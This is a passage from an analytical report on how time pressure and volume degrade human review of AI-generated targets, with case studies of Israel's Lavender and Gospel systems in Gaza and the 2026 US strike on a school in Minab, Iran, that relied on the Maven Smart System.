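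Average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × variability × average checking time

The load is the share of the reviewer's capacity that arrivals use, here 50 ÷ 60, which makes the first part of the formula 5. Variability is 1 in the usual textbook case, where most checks are short and a few are long, and 0.5 if every check takes the same time. In the textbook case, an item waits five minutes for its one-minute check, so review takes about six minutes in total.

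If 58 items arrive each hour, the first part of the formula rises to 29 and each item spends about 30 minutes waiting and being checked. A 16 per cent rise in arrivals has made the delay five times as long. At 59 an hour the delay is an hour, and at 60 the queue never settles. Making every check the same length would roughly halve these delays but wouldn't remove the sharp rise near full capacity.

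Capacity also depends on the share of time spent reviewing. A reviewer who can check 60 items an hour but spends a fifth of each hour on other tasks can handle only 48. If 50 arrive each hour for each reviewer, the backlog grows by two per reviewer per hour, or 40 across a cell of twenty, until reviewers drop items or speed up.

A missile launcher can drive away within minutes, so a half-hour delay gives a reviewer with a backlog good reason to hurry. With 58 items arriving an hour, cutting the average check from 60 seconds to 53 is enough to bring the delay back down from 30 minutes to six. Everyone in the room would notice the shorter delay, but it is much harder to notice what the reviewer might have seen with seven more seconds on each check.

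Bartolucci and Vivo show that this behaviour can be rational, with no need for laziness or bias. Their reviewer glances at each AI output, estimates the risk that it is wrong, and examines it only if the risk is above a threshold:

Threshold = cost of a reviewer's time ÷ (skill at finding errors × cost of a missed error)

As the queue lengthens, each minute spent on one item delays more of the others, so the threshold for review rises. In one simulation, the threshold climbs from 11 per cent to 33 per cent when risky items become more common, because the extra risky items use up the time available for checking. The reviewer then lets through, unexamined, items that seem to have almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

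If a missed error means a strike on a family, the harm is so great that, under the same formula, reviewers should examine nearly every target, however long the queue. Whether they do depends on how much weight they give that harm. If their headquarters asks about delays every hour but about mistakes only once a month, they learn to give it little weight.

Reviewers can also respond by skipping items. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) models an operator, such as an airport baggage screener, who can check an item carefully, check it normally, skip it or rest. Careful checks are worth more, but they tire the operator, and a tired operator is slower on the next item. The best choice therefore depends on the length of the queue and the operator's fatigue. Skipping keeps the queue under control, but Gupta and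 Srivastava advise designers to limit arrivals so that skipping is not the best option.

### What reviewers do under load

Measurements from other kinds of work fit these predictions. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review is real only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the reviewers' available time. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

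A software company offers a closer parallel to a throughput goal. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year, and the company came close to it in ten months. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

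The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The share of changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 per cent to 21 per cent, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Automated tools reviewed much of the rest. The company measured success by the number of finished changes, which reflected the gain in output but not the decline in human review.

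He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although this is a coarse measure that misses many defects. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the changes may have been safe to begin with. This supports lighter checking where the software is good, but the case is weaker for military strikes, which can't be undone as a faulty code change can.

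### Counting the mistakes that get through

Time matters because it affects how many mistakes reviewers catch. The number they let through is:

Wrong approvals = targets × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

If 10 per cent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the errors lets 80 wrong targets through, and one who catches 90 per cent lets 10 through. These catch rates are invented, and experiments would have to measure how they vary with review time. If 40 per cent of the proposals were wrong, which is one reading of Maven's 2024 test score, the same two reviewers would let through 320 and 40.

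Several weak checks can combine into a stronger one, but only if they fail on different targets. If four reviewers each catch 20 per cent of the mistakes that reach them, independently of one another, about 41 of every 100 mistakes get through. If all four look at the same misleading picture on the same screen, they may all miss the same 80. In that case the extra three reviewers add person-time and approvals but catch no more mistakes.

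Sorting helps here if the careful reviewers see everything that goes forward. Suppose staff pass them only 100 items, 10 of which are wrong, and the reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors with 11.4 minutes for each item. One mistake then gets through instead of 80. That figure leaves out real targets dismissed in the four-second sort, which need to be counted separately.

Not every wrong approval leads to a wrong strike. If the reviewer who missed 80 errors also approved all the genuine targets, the approved list has 980 entries, and about 8 per cent of them are wrong. A force with weapons for only 30 of them, chosen without regard to which are wrong, would make two or three mistaken strikes on average. With the better reviewer's list, it would make about one in every 90 strikes. Having few weapons therefore limits the harm from poor review, but a force that gains weapons as well as targets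 loses that limit.

Better software can still lead to more mistakes if the number of targets rises. If reviewers miss half of the wrong targets, then at 100 targets an hour with 10 per cent wrong, they pass five mistakes an hour. If the software improves until only 5 per cent are wrong, but the rate rises to 1,000 an hour, they pass 25. Naito argues that in any work where errors do severe harm, what counts is the absolute number of failures, which rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. The example is optimistic, because it assumes reviewers catch the same share of mistakes with a tenth of the time per target.

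Headquarters see the mistakes that reviewers catch but may never learn of the others. In the example with 100 wrong targets in 1,000, the careless reviewer rejects 20 and the careful one 90. A commander who looked only at their rejection rates, 2 per cent and 9 per cent, could easily conclude that the careless reviewer had better software.

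## What is known about the 20-second approvals in Gaza?

The best-known account of how long a reviewer spent on each target in a war comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of the war in Gaza by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language sister Local Call published it on 3 April 2024. Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that produced targets for assassination. One reported normally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing.

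The Lavender system marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explained that Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group or be close to one. The army can then set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026).

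According to Rehak, the scores come from positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with people the army already counts as militants and looks for others whose data resemble theirs, without a list of confirmed civilians to learn from. The data can include phone locations, messages, payments and family ties. This is a weakness because a militant's cousin or neighbour may go to the same places and phone the same people.

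Abraham's sources said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 people. According to Ynetnews, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and concluded that 90 per cent were accurate. Abraham reports that from then on, officers did not have to examine why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence behind the choice.

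### What the check could find

The 20 seconds went mainly to checking that the person was male. That makes sense if the armed wings have no female fighters, because any woman on the list would then be a mistake. The check could catch the error if, for example, a fighter's wife was using the phone the software had linked to him, but not if his brother was using it. It also could not distinguish fighters from men with loose or no connections to an armed group, and Abraham's sources said the system sometimes marked such men.

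If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. If, for illustration, a fifth of these were women, a perfect check that each target was male would remove 740 people and leave 2,960 men listed by mistake. The error rate would fall only from 10 per cent to about 8.

The error rate is uncertain. It comes from officers' descriptions of the army's own sample, and the size of that sample is not public. If the unit counted loosely connected men as members when it checked the predictions, the true rate was higher. The rate would also change with the threshold, because a lower threshold includes people who look less like known militants.

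The check came after Lavender marked someone and before the strike. It took the place of what the US military calls vetting, which means checking that a target's file describes it correctly. After the check, a tool called Where's Daddy? tracked the marked men and alerted the army when they came home, according to The Conversation. Officers also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior operative, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), an article on Israel's use of AI in the war.

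The 20 seconds is therefore one officer's time per decision at one step. It leaves out the time others spent gathering data, estimating harm and planning the strike, which nobody has reported. But when the allowed harm is fixed in advance, the later weighing of harm can become a check of the estimate against that limit. And if everyone at the later steps assumed that the man was a militant, none of their work would have corrected a mistake about who he was.

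### The Gospel and the demand for targets

The officer's 20 seconds applied to people marked by Lavender. Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), handled fixed targets such as buildings, and Fire Factory helped to plan air strikes (IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean studies institute). No comparable figure has emerged for buildings, so it would be wrong to multiply 20 seconds by the total number of strikes.

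The most quoted figures on the Gospel come from Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military during its May 2021 operation in Gaza. He said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year there and that the machine had produced 100 in one day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that these are rates of target production, not of air strikes. He also compared one day of an operation with a yearly total, and that day's output may not have been typical.

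Strike counts from the later war are much higher. Ben Daniel (2026) relays two in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an openly polemical analysis for +972, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) gives a third.

| Figure | What it counts | Kind of figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 a year, before 2021 | Targets produced for Gaza | Former military chief's claim | 0.14 |
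| 100 in one day, May 2021 | Targets produced for Gaza | Former military chief's claim | 100 |
| 1,500 in about 48 hours, October 2023 | Targets struck | Military chief's figure, as a newspaper later reported it (Ben Daniel) | 750 |
| 15,000 in 35 days, to 10 November 2023 | Targets struck | Army's count (Ben Daniel) | 429 |
| More than 22,000 by mid-December 2023 | Targets struck | Count in a news report (OPB) | About 320 |

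A hundred new targets a day would have supplied less than a quarter of the strikes in the first 35 days. The rest could have come from Lavender, older lists, troops on the ground or the Gospel producing targets faster than that, but the published figures do not show how many came from each. A Washington Post investigation found that the Gospel could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets, according to The Jerusalem Post.

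The army seems to have run short of approved targets very early. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then head of the military, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied, according to a later Yedioth Ahronoth account quoted by Ben Daniel. American planners usually have the opposite problem, with more targets listed than their aircraft can reach. When aircraft are waiting for targets, each quick approval is more likely to end in a strike.

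One of Abraham's sources, an intelligence officer, described the same demand. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," the officer said, in Ynetnews's translation. Before the war, an Israeli brigadier general, whom Abraham identifies as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, had complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. The general wanted a machine that could produce thousands of potential targets during a war.

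Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders wanted destruction on a scale the old procedures could not sustain, and that this scale would have been impossible without AI. His first claim fits the reported exchange. The second is harder to establish, because Netanyahu also reportedly told Halevi to bring down buildings whether or not they were approved targets. A government willing to do that might have bombed as heavily without the software, though it would have had more trouble presenting each strike as an attack on a particular militant.

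### The military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects the account. It responded immediately to *‘Lavender’* with a statement, which the Guardian printed as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF calls some of the claims baseless and says others reflect a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denies using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It says Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

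The IDF also says in the statement that after a target is identified, commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike, never of a whole category, and do not attack if the harm would be excessive. It says most munitions are precision-guided, and for the rest the aircraft's systems calculate a release point. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It adds that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians and uses the civilians as human shields.

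The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation that June and last updated it in October 2026. It says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for a target, and that the Gospel only suggests objects, each of which an analyst must research thoroughly. According to the IDF, both tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of errors.

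Most of the IDF's account describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if the army had relaxed its rules in practice. Checking that a target is male is not a thorough exploration, so either the officer was ignoring the procedure or someone had told officers that they need not follow it. Abraham's sources say it was the latter, describing sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. In its two statements, the IDF did not say how long analysts spent on a target, how many they rejected or how often the tools were wrong.

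Abraham writes of an officer authorising a bombing, but the IDF says intelligence officers never decide on strikes. The officer may have cleared names for a list from which commanders then ordered attacks. In that case, a commander would still have had to approve each attack, but based on an identification that took someone 20 seconds.

A database can hold a score for every person in it, so the word "database" does not show whether officers treated a high score as an identification. The IDF denies that any AI tries to predict who is a militant, which directly contradicts Woodcock and Rehak's description, and outsiders cannot inspect the software. The IDF has changed its wording on the Gospel. In an earlier statement, which Dawn quotes, it said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". It later said the tools cannot generate targets on their own. The IDF may have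 meant suggestions in the earlier statement, but then Kochavi's 100 targets in a day may have been suggestions as well.

### Was there really no time?

One defence of Lavender is that Israel had to fight too quickly for careful checks. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026), an Israel National News op-ed by the researcher Amy Neustein, calls the system an inevitable part of the conflict. Lebanon24's *Who Chooses the Targets in Gaza?* reports that her reasons include the more than 240 hostages in Gaza, American and European pressure to finish quickly, threats on several other fronts and the cost of keeping reservists in uniform. She argues that American forces in Afghanistan had almost two decades to study their targets and Israel did not. She also believes that matching phone records, surveillance material and face-recognition data by hand at the scale needed would have taken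 a long time.

The officer whose checks took 20 seconds did "dozens" a day, according to the fuller quotation in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*. If dozens means 60, the checks took 20 minutes in total. An officer who did nothing else in an eight-hour shift could have given each of the 60 targets eight minutes. The officer probably had other work, but none of the accounts describes it.

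Checking all 37,000 people on the list for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in under three days. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 3,100 hours, or 39 days for the same team. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours, or about 46 days for a hundred officers and more than a year for ten.

So the defence holds for a full investigation of everyone on the list, at least in the first weeks and with a small staff. It does not explain why a check took 20 seconds instead of five minutes, because a few dozen more officers could have supplied the extra time within a couple of weeks. The army also needed to check only the people it was about to attack, not everyone on the list. Spending ten minutes on each of the 15,000 targets it struck in the first 35 days, including buildings, would have required about nine officers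 a day.

A suspected militant's membership of an armed group doesn't change within hours, as a missile launcher's location can. Officers could therefore have studied the evidence against him days before the tracking tool reported him at home, leaving only his location and the people around him to check at the last moment. Abraham's sources said the army bombed men at home, usually at night and with their families present, because they were easier to find there.

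Fortune (2024) reports, from the same investigation, that officers gave only seconds to each person partly because the list was so long and partly because most people on it were so unimportant. The second reason is a judgment about the targets' value rather than a result of time pressure. Three officers told Abraham that the army used only unguided bombs on the junior operatives Lavender marked, to save more expensive weapons. One explained that the army would not strike a junior target in a high-rise, because that would take a costly bomb that could destroy a single floor, but would bring down a smaller building on everyone in it (TRT World). The army limited what it spent on weapons for these men, and it seems likely that it limited officers' time on them for the same reason.

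These accounts also weaken Neustein's argument that without automation the army might have fallen back on cruder, less precise attacks. If the officers are right, the army used the less precise bombs on the men the software found. The IDF disputes this, saying it chooses munitions target by target.

The army may also have trusted the software. A commander who believed that nine in ten names were correct could have decided that spending another five minutes on each would find too few errors to be worth it. That reason is more respectable than indifference, but it still means choosing to accept the remaining errors, each of which could kill a family. From the sample, the army knew roughly how many of its targets were mistakes, but not which ones. Only checking each individual could identify them, and the check the officers described was too short for that.

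### How strong the evidence is

The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of their own routine for junior targets in the early stages of the war. The other five officers support the wider picture of heavy reliance on Lavender, but *'Lavender'* does not present 20 seconds as an army-wide average or an order. Checks on senior commanders may have taken much longer, and practice may have changed later.

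The Guardian's parallel report, which UPI (2024) describes, also gave the figure of 37,000, but it is not independent confirmation because +972 had shared its officers' accounts with the newspaper. Fortune could not verify the accounts itself. In September 2026, Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 anonymous soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The directors say in a statement, published by the Bolivian newspaper Los Tiempos as *NAZA* (2026), that they had already used some of the testimony in earlier reports, so the 24 may include some of the original six.

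Critics have questioned how the directors verified these accounts. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film offers no independent verification, that its makers did not ask the IDF for a reply, and that the 24 interviews cover subjects as different as an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives and soldiers allegedly burning homes. Raviv Drucker, an investigative journalist at Israel's Channel 13, told Abraham that in his own reporting, soldiers' accounts had sometimes proved inaccurate or impossible to verify. Abraham answered that the Guardian's editors had seen the raw material and that the film-makers had verified the soldiers' identities and the cases they described (The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026)). Readers cannot check that verification themselves, since publishing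 it could expose the soldiers.

The Washington Post's reporting is a stronger check because it rests on other sources. According to The Jerusalem Post, it found that senior IDF officers had argued about the quality of AI-produced intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. This supports the idea that review was a concern inside the army, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second figure. In the same Washington Post article, republished by the NZ Herald, the IDF said the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. An intelligence official also said an officer must sign off on every recommendation, a requirement that a 20-second approval would meet.

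Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the IDF uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. On the approvals, its press release, *Gaza*, attributes the claim of insufficient scrutiny to others' reports and says that attacks that harm civilians as a result would violate the laws of war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* adds that Human Rights Watch could not fully establish which data Lavender uses.

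*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims, including +972's, without access to the IDF's systems. Such software commonly records when a user opens a file and when they approve it. If Lavender did so, the IDF has logs that would show how long the checks took and how many names the officers rejected, but it has not published them.

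## How fast was targeting in the 2026 war on Iran, and what went wrong at Minab?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In Gaza, Israeli commanders had run short of approved targets within two days. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, started this war with a target list it had built over decades. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Officials have since leaked parts of the Pentagon's investigation of that strike. Their accounts are the most detailed public description of how a wrong target can pass through a kill chain that relies on the Maven Smart System.

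### From 1,000 targets a day to 300

The figure of more than 1,000 comes from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, which adds that the Israeli air force struck over 750 more in the same period. Centcom's running totals were a little lower. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported 900 targets after 24 hours, 1,200 after 48 and 1,700 after 72, so the second day added only 300. Centcom then claimed more than 5,000 in the first ten days (Mobility Engineering, *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*) and more than 12,300 in a month (Kurdistan24, *CENTCOM*, 2026). On 8 April the White House put the count at more than 13,000 in 38 days (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

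| American targets struck | Whose figure | Average per day | One target every |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Think tank's count (CSIS) | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 900 in the first 24 hours | Centcom's claim (The Jerusalem Post) | 900 | 96 seconds |
| 1,700 in 72 hours | Centcom's claim (The Jerusalem Post) | 567 | 2.5 minutes |
| More than 5,000 in 10 days | Centcom's claim (Mobility Engineering) | 500 | 2.9 minutes |
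| 300 to 500 a day after Day 10 | Think tank's estimate (CSIS) | 300 to 500 | 2.9 to 4.8 minutes |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | White House's claim (Klare) | 342 | 4.2 minutes |

These are all counts of targets struck, reported by the side that struck them. Nobody has published how many proposed targets the American staff rejected, so the total number of targeting decisions is unknown.

The supply of weapons explains much of the pattern. CSIS thinks Centcom eased off after the first day to save Tomahawks and similar long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. The pace rose again between the seventh and tenth days, because American aircraft could by then fly over much of Iran and drop bombs that cost less than $100,000. It then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, as aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest and the original target list was probably running out. Staff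 need time to identify and validate new targets and plan each attack. If the list was running out, the later pace is better evidence than the first day of how fast the targeting staff could work, although it also depended on how many aircraft could fly.

People usually cite the first day as proof of what AI can do. In its explainer on Maven, CSIS says the system helped strike those 1,000 targets and calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The baseline appears to be the "under 100 a day" that an anonymous official gave to Katrina Manson, which is doubtful for the reasons already given. CSIS's own study of the air campaign points instead to the long-standing target list. A military that has spent decades listing targets, and has assembled enough missiles and aircraft, can strike a great many of them on the first day with or without new software. Maven may well have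 helped rank the targets and match them to weapons, but the first-day total doesn't show how much it contributed.

The same official also claimed a higher capacity of 5,000 targets a day, but this was never tested in the war because even the busiest day reached only a fifth of that.

### Where the first thousand came from

"One target every 86 seconds" is the average gap between targets struck, not the time somebody had to review each one. If fifty missiles land in the same minute, the gap is about a second, even if analysts spent weeks on each of the fifty files.

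Much of the work on the opening targets was done well before the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a republished Washington Post investigation, cites a former senior defence official who said the United States had developed plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades. The Israeli military said Israel and the United States had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building lists. Two people familiar with the planning said that many of the listed locations came from Israeli intelligence. Another said that staff added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack, but did not say where those came from.

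According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people would also have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes to confirm that they were legitimate. He relies on former military leaders' descriptions of normal practice, and they did not claim to know what reviewers did in this case.

A target list built over decades can include thorough files that describe buildings as they were ten years ago. Re-vetting is meant to catch this. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 person-hours, or 21 analysts working one eight-hour shift. Spending an hour on each would take 125 analysts for one shift or 63 for two. That is a modest effort for an organisation the size of the Pentagon, provided that planners had settled on the 1,000 targets in time.

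The fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation is a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Unnamed officials directly involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Analysts also had thousands of other records to update. A person familiar with the targeting process told the Washington Post that the number of targets could have overwhelmed Centcom's intelligence staff.

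### What Admiral Cooper's "seconds" cover

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, made his claim about turning "hours and sometimes even days into seconds" on 11 March, the twelfth day of the war. He said in the same statement that AI tools help his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds".

The only process he described was sorting data, at the start of the kill chain, and he reserved the final decision, at the end, for people. He did not mention the checks in between, such as vetting, legal advice and the estimate of civilian harm, so his statement does not show whether Centcom did those in seconds.

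The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described time savings later in the kill chain. They said that in past conflicts staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, work that included assessing how the targets fit the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Centcom's staff did much of this in several minutes with Maven. American doctrine treats the fit with objectives as part of validation, which requires judgment. By the officials' account, then, Maven saved time on at least one judgment as well as on collecting data.

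"Several minutes" does not give a time per decision, because the officials did not say how many targets were on a list or how many people worked on it. If one person spent five minutes on a list, that would be six seconds per target for 50 targets, or a minute per target for five. It is also unclear whether those people later went back to individual targets.

### A school on a former naval base

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the base. On the morning of 28 February the school was calling parents to collect their children because the bombing had begun. Abdollah Karyanipak, who had come for his two sons, told the Washington Post that he was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. Both boys, aged seven and eight, died.

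Bloomberg's sources said two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News's count of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, and later 168 children and 14 teachers. Bloomberg calls the strike the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

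Early sources disagreed about what the Americans believed they were attacking. One person told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at Centcom had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Bloomberg's later account agrees and adds that the database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

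To keep such records current, the Pentagon gives each location in the DIA's database a number and makes one agency responsible for updating the intelligence on it. For the Minab site, this was probably either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post.

### What changed on the ground, and who noticed

The changes that made the record out of date were visible in satellite images. Images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. Between 2015 and early 2016, new walls separated the school from the base, and the school got its own entrances. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings. An analyst who compared the old and new images would have had strong reason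 to doubt the record.

Bloomberg's sources said at least one analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which planners use to choose targets. CNN's sources gave a similar account in July. According to Straight Arrow News' summary of CNN's report, *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the analyst's note was in a separate intelligence tool, while staff built the strike list from the official database. The information needed to take the school off the list had therefore been in the American intelligence system for about seven years.

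Before the war, analysts tried to update the records but didn't finish. They updated mobile and higher-threat sites before fixed ones, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), another summary of the CNN report. This order is reasonable for hitting the intended target, because a missile launcher may have moved since it was last recorded. But it is a poor order for protecting civilians, because a building's use can change, and the older its record, the more likely it is that someone else has moved in.

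### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN reported on 7 July that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform marked intelligence on Iranian targets as out of date and in need of re-vetting. Three sources said senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that the decision directly contributed to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes one source on the mistake: "It was obviously old info."

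The many articles about these warnings all rely on CNN's reporting, which cites three sources. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the account. No public report names the commanders, and the Washington Post could not establish who had approved the Minab target, though a three-star officer usually gives such approval.

The alerts marked the intelligence as old, and no alert in any of the accounts identified a school. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If so, a large share of the target list probably carried the same alert, which would have done little to help commanders find the few targets that were wrong. Acting on the alerts would have meant re-vetting hundreds of targets in a few days or striking fewer on the first day.

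The US could have struck fewer targets, but there was a military reason not to. Pentagon planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, Bloomberg's sources said, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list because it can threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf. Holding back half the list would have given up some of the surprise. But that argument applies much more to launchers, radars and headquarters than to a building that had looked the same for years. A fixed site with an old record and no known threat inside could have waited a week for somebody to check a recent image. The pace of strikes dropped to 300 on the second day, by Centcom's count, so the campaign was slowing anyway.

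### From Maven's list to the launch

Staff entered the uncorrected record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out among the recommended targets for the first day, according to people involved in the investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven is now used between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review.

Some of Centcom's staff also expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg's sources could not explain where this expectation came from. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps the main responsibility for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

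The CNN and Bloomberg accounts seem to conflict. CNN reported that a system warned that the intelligence was old and senior commanders overrode it, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on a system to warn them and it didn't. Both could be right, because they may concern different people and different software. If the alerts appeared in the platform where analysts develop targets but did not carry over into Maven, an officer working in Maven would have seen no warning on the target and could have been reassured by that. No account says whether the alerts carried over. It would be useful for the full report to settle this, because the remedy depends on it. If officers could see the warning, they need a rule against skipping it, and if they couldn't, the two systems need connecting.

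The last human check, in the final day or two, may not have helped either. Albergotti's sources said a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes, but they did not know whether anyone had asked. A reviewer with only the current image and the old description might not have noticed an anomaly, because the file also listed a building there.

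### The team that did not review the site

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme had the job of checking who was living, working or studying near a target. Congress directed the Pentagon in a 2019 law to reduce civilian casualties, after a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Biden administration set up the programme. Its teams work with commanders on planning, help to compile no-strike lists that include schools, and suggest smaller or more precise weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). The administration expanded this work after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

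Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of it. The programme once had around 200 people, about 30 of them at a dedicated centre, according to ProPublica reporting cited by Straight Arrow News. Former staff told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated about 90 per cent of the mission. Bloomberg's sources gave the same percentage and said fewer than 20 staff remained. Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one, though ProPublica reports that officials later refilled a few of the posts.

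Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such a review was never mandatory, although it had become routine in recent years. The officials blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Restoring the team to ten people would therefore not have helped if nobody consulted it.

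The ten-person team would probably have improved the chances of finding the school, but it might still have missed it. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether the normal checks, which include mapping the civilian surroundings and assessing who is likely to be present, would have raised questions. Ten people also could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days, since at an hour per target each person would have needed 100 hours. They could, however, have started with the sites most likely to contain civilians, and a building with its own street entrance beside a military base in a town is a fair candidate. While mapping the base's surroundings, they might also have found the school in a business listing, without secret intelligence.

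### Human error or AI?

In the first weeks, officials and former officials blamed people rather than AI. The New York Times report of 11 March, in a passage that Klare cites, quoted officials who thought new technology an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for target lists, saying they had missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or had failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can compare far more images and documents than a person can.

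The later account, from inside the investigation, adds AI as a contributing cause. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, and that the old intelligence, the compressed schedule and the cuts to civilian protection also contributed. They described a cascade of preventable failures and an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one.

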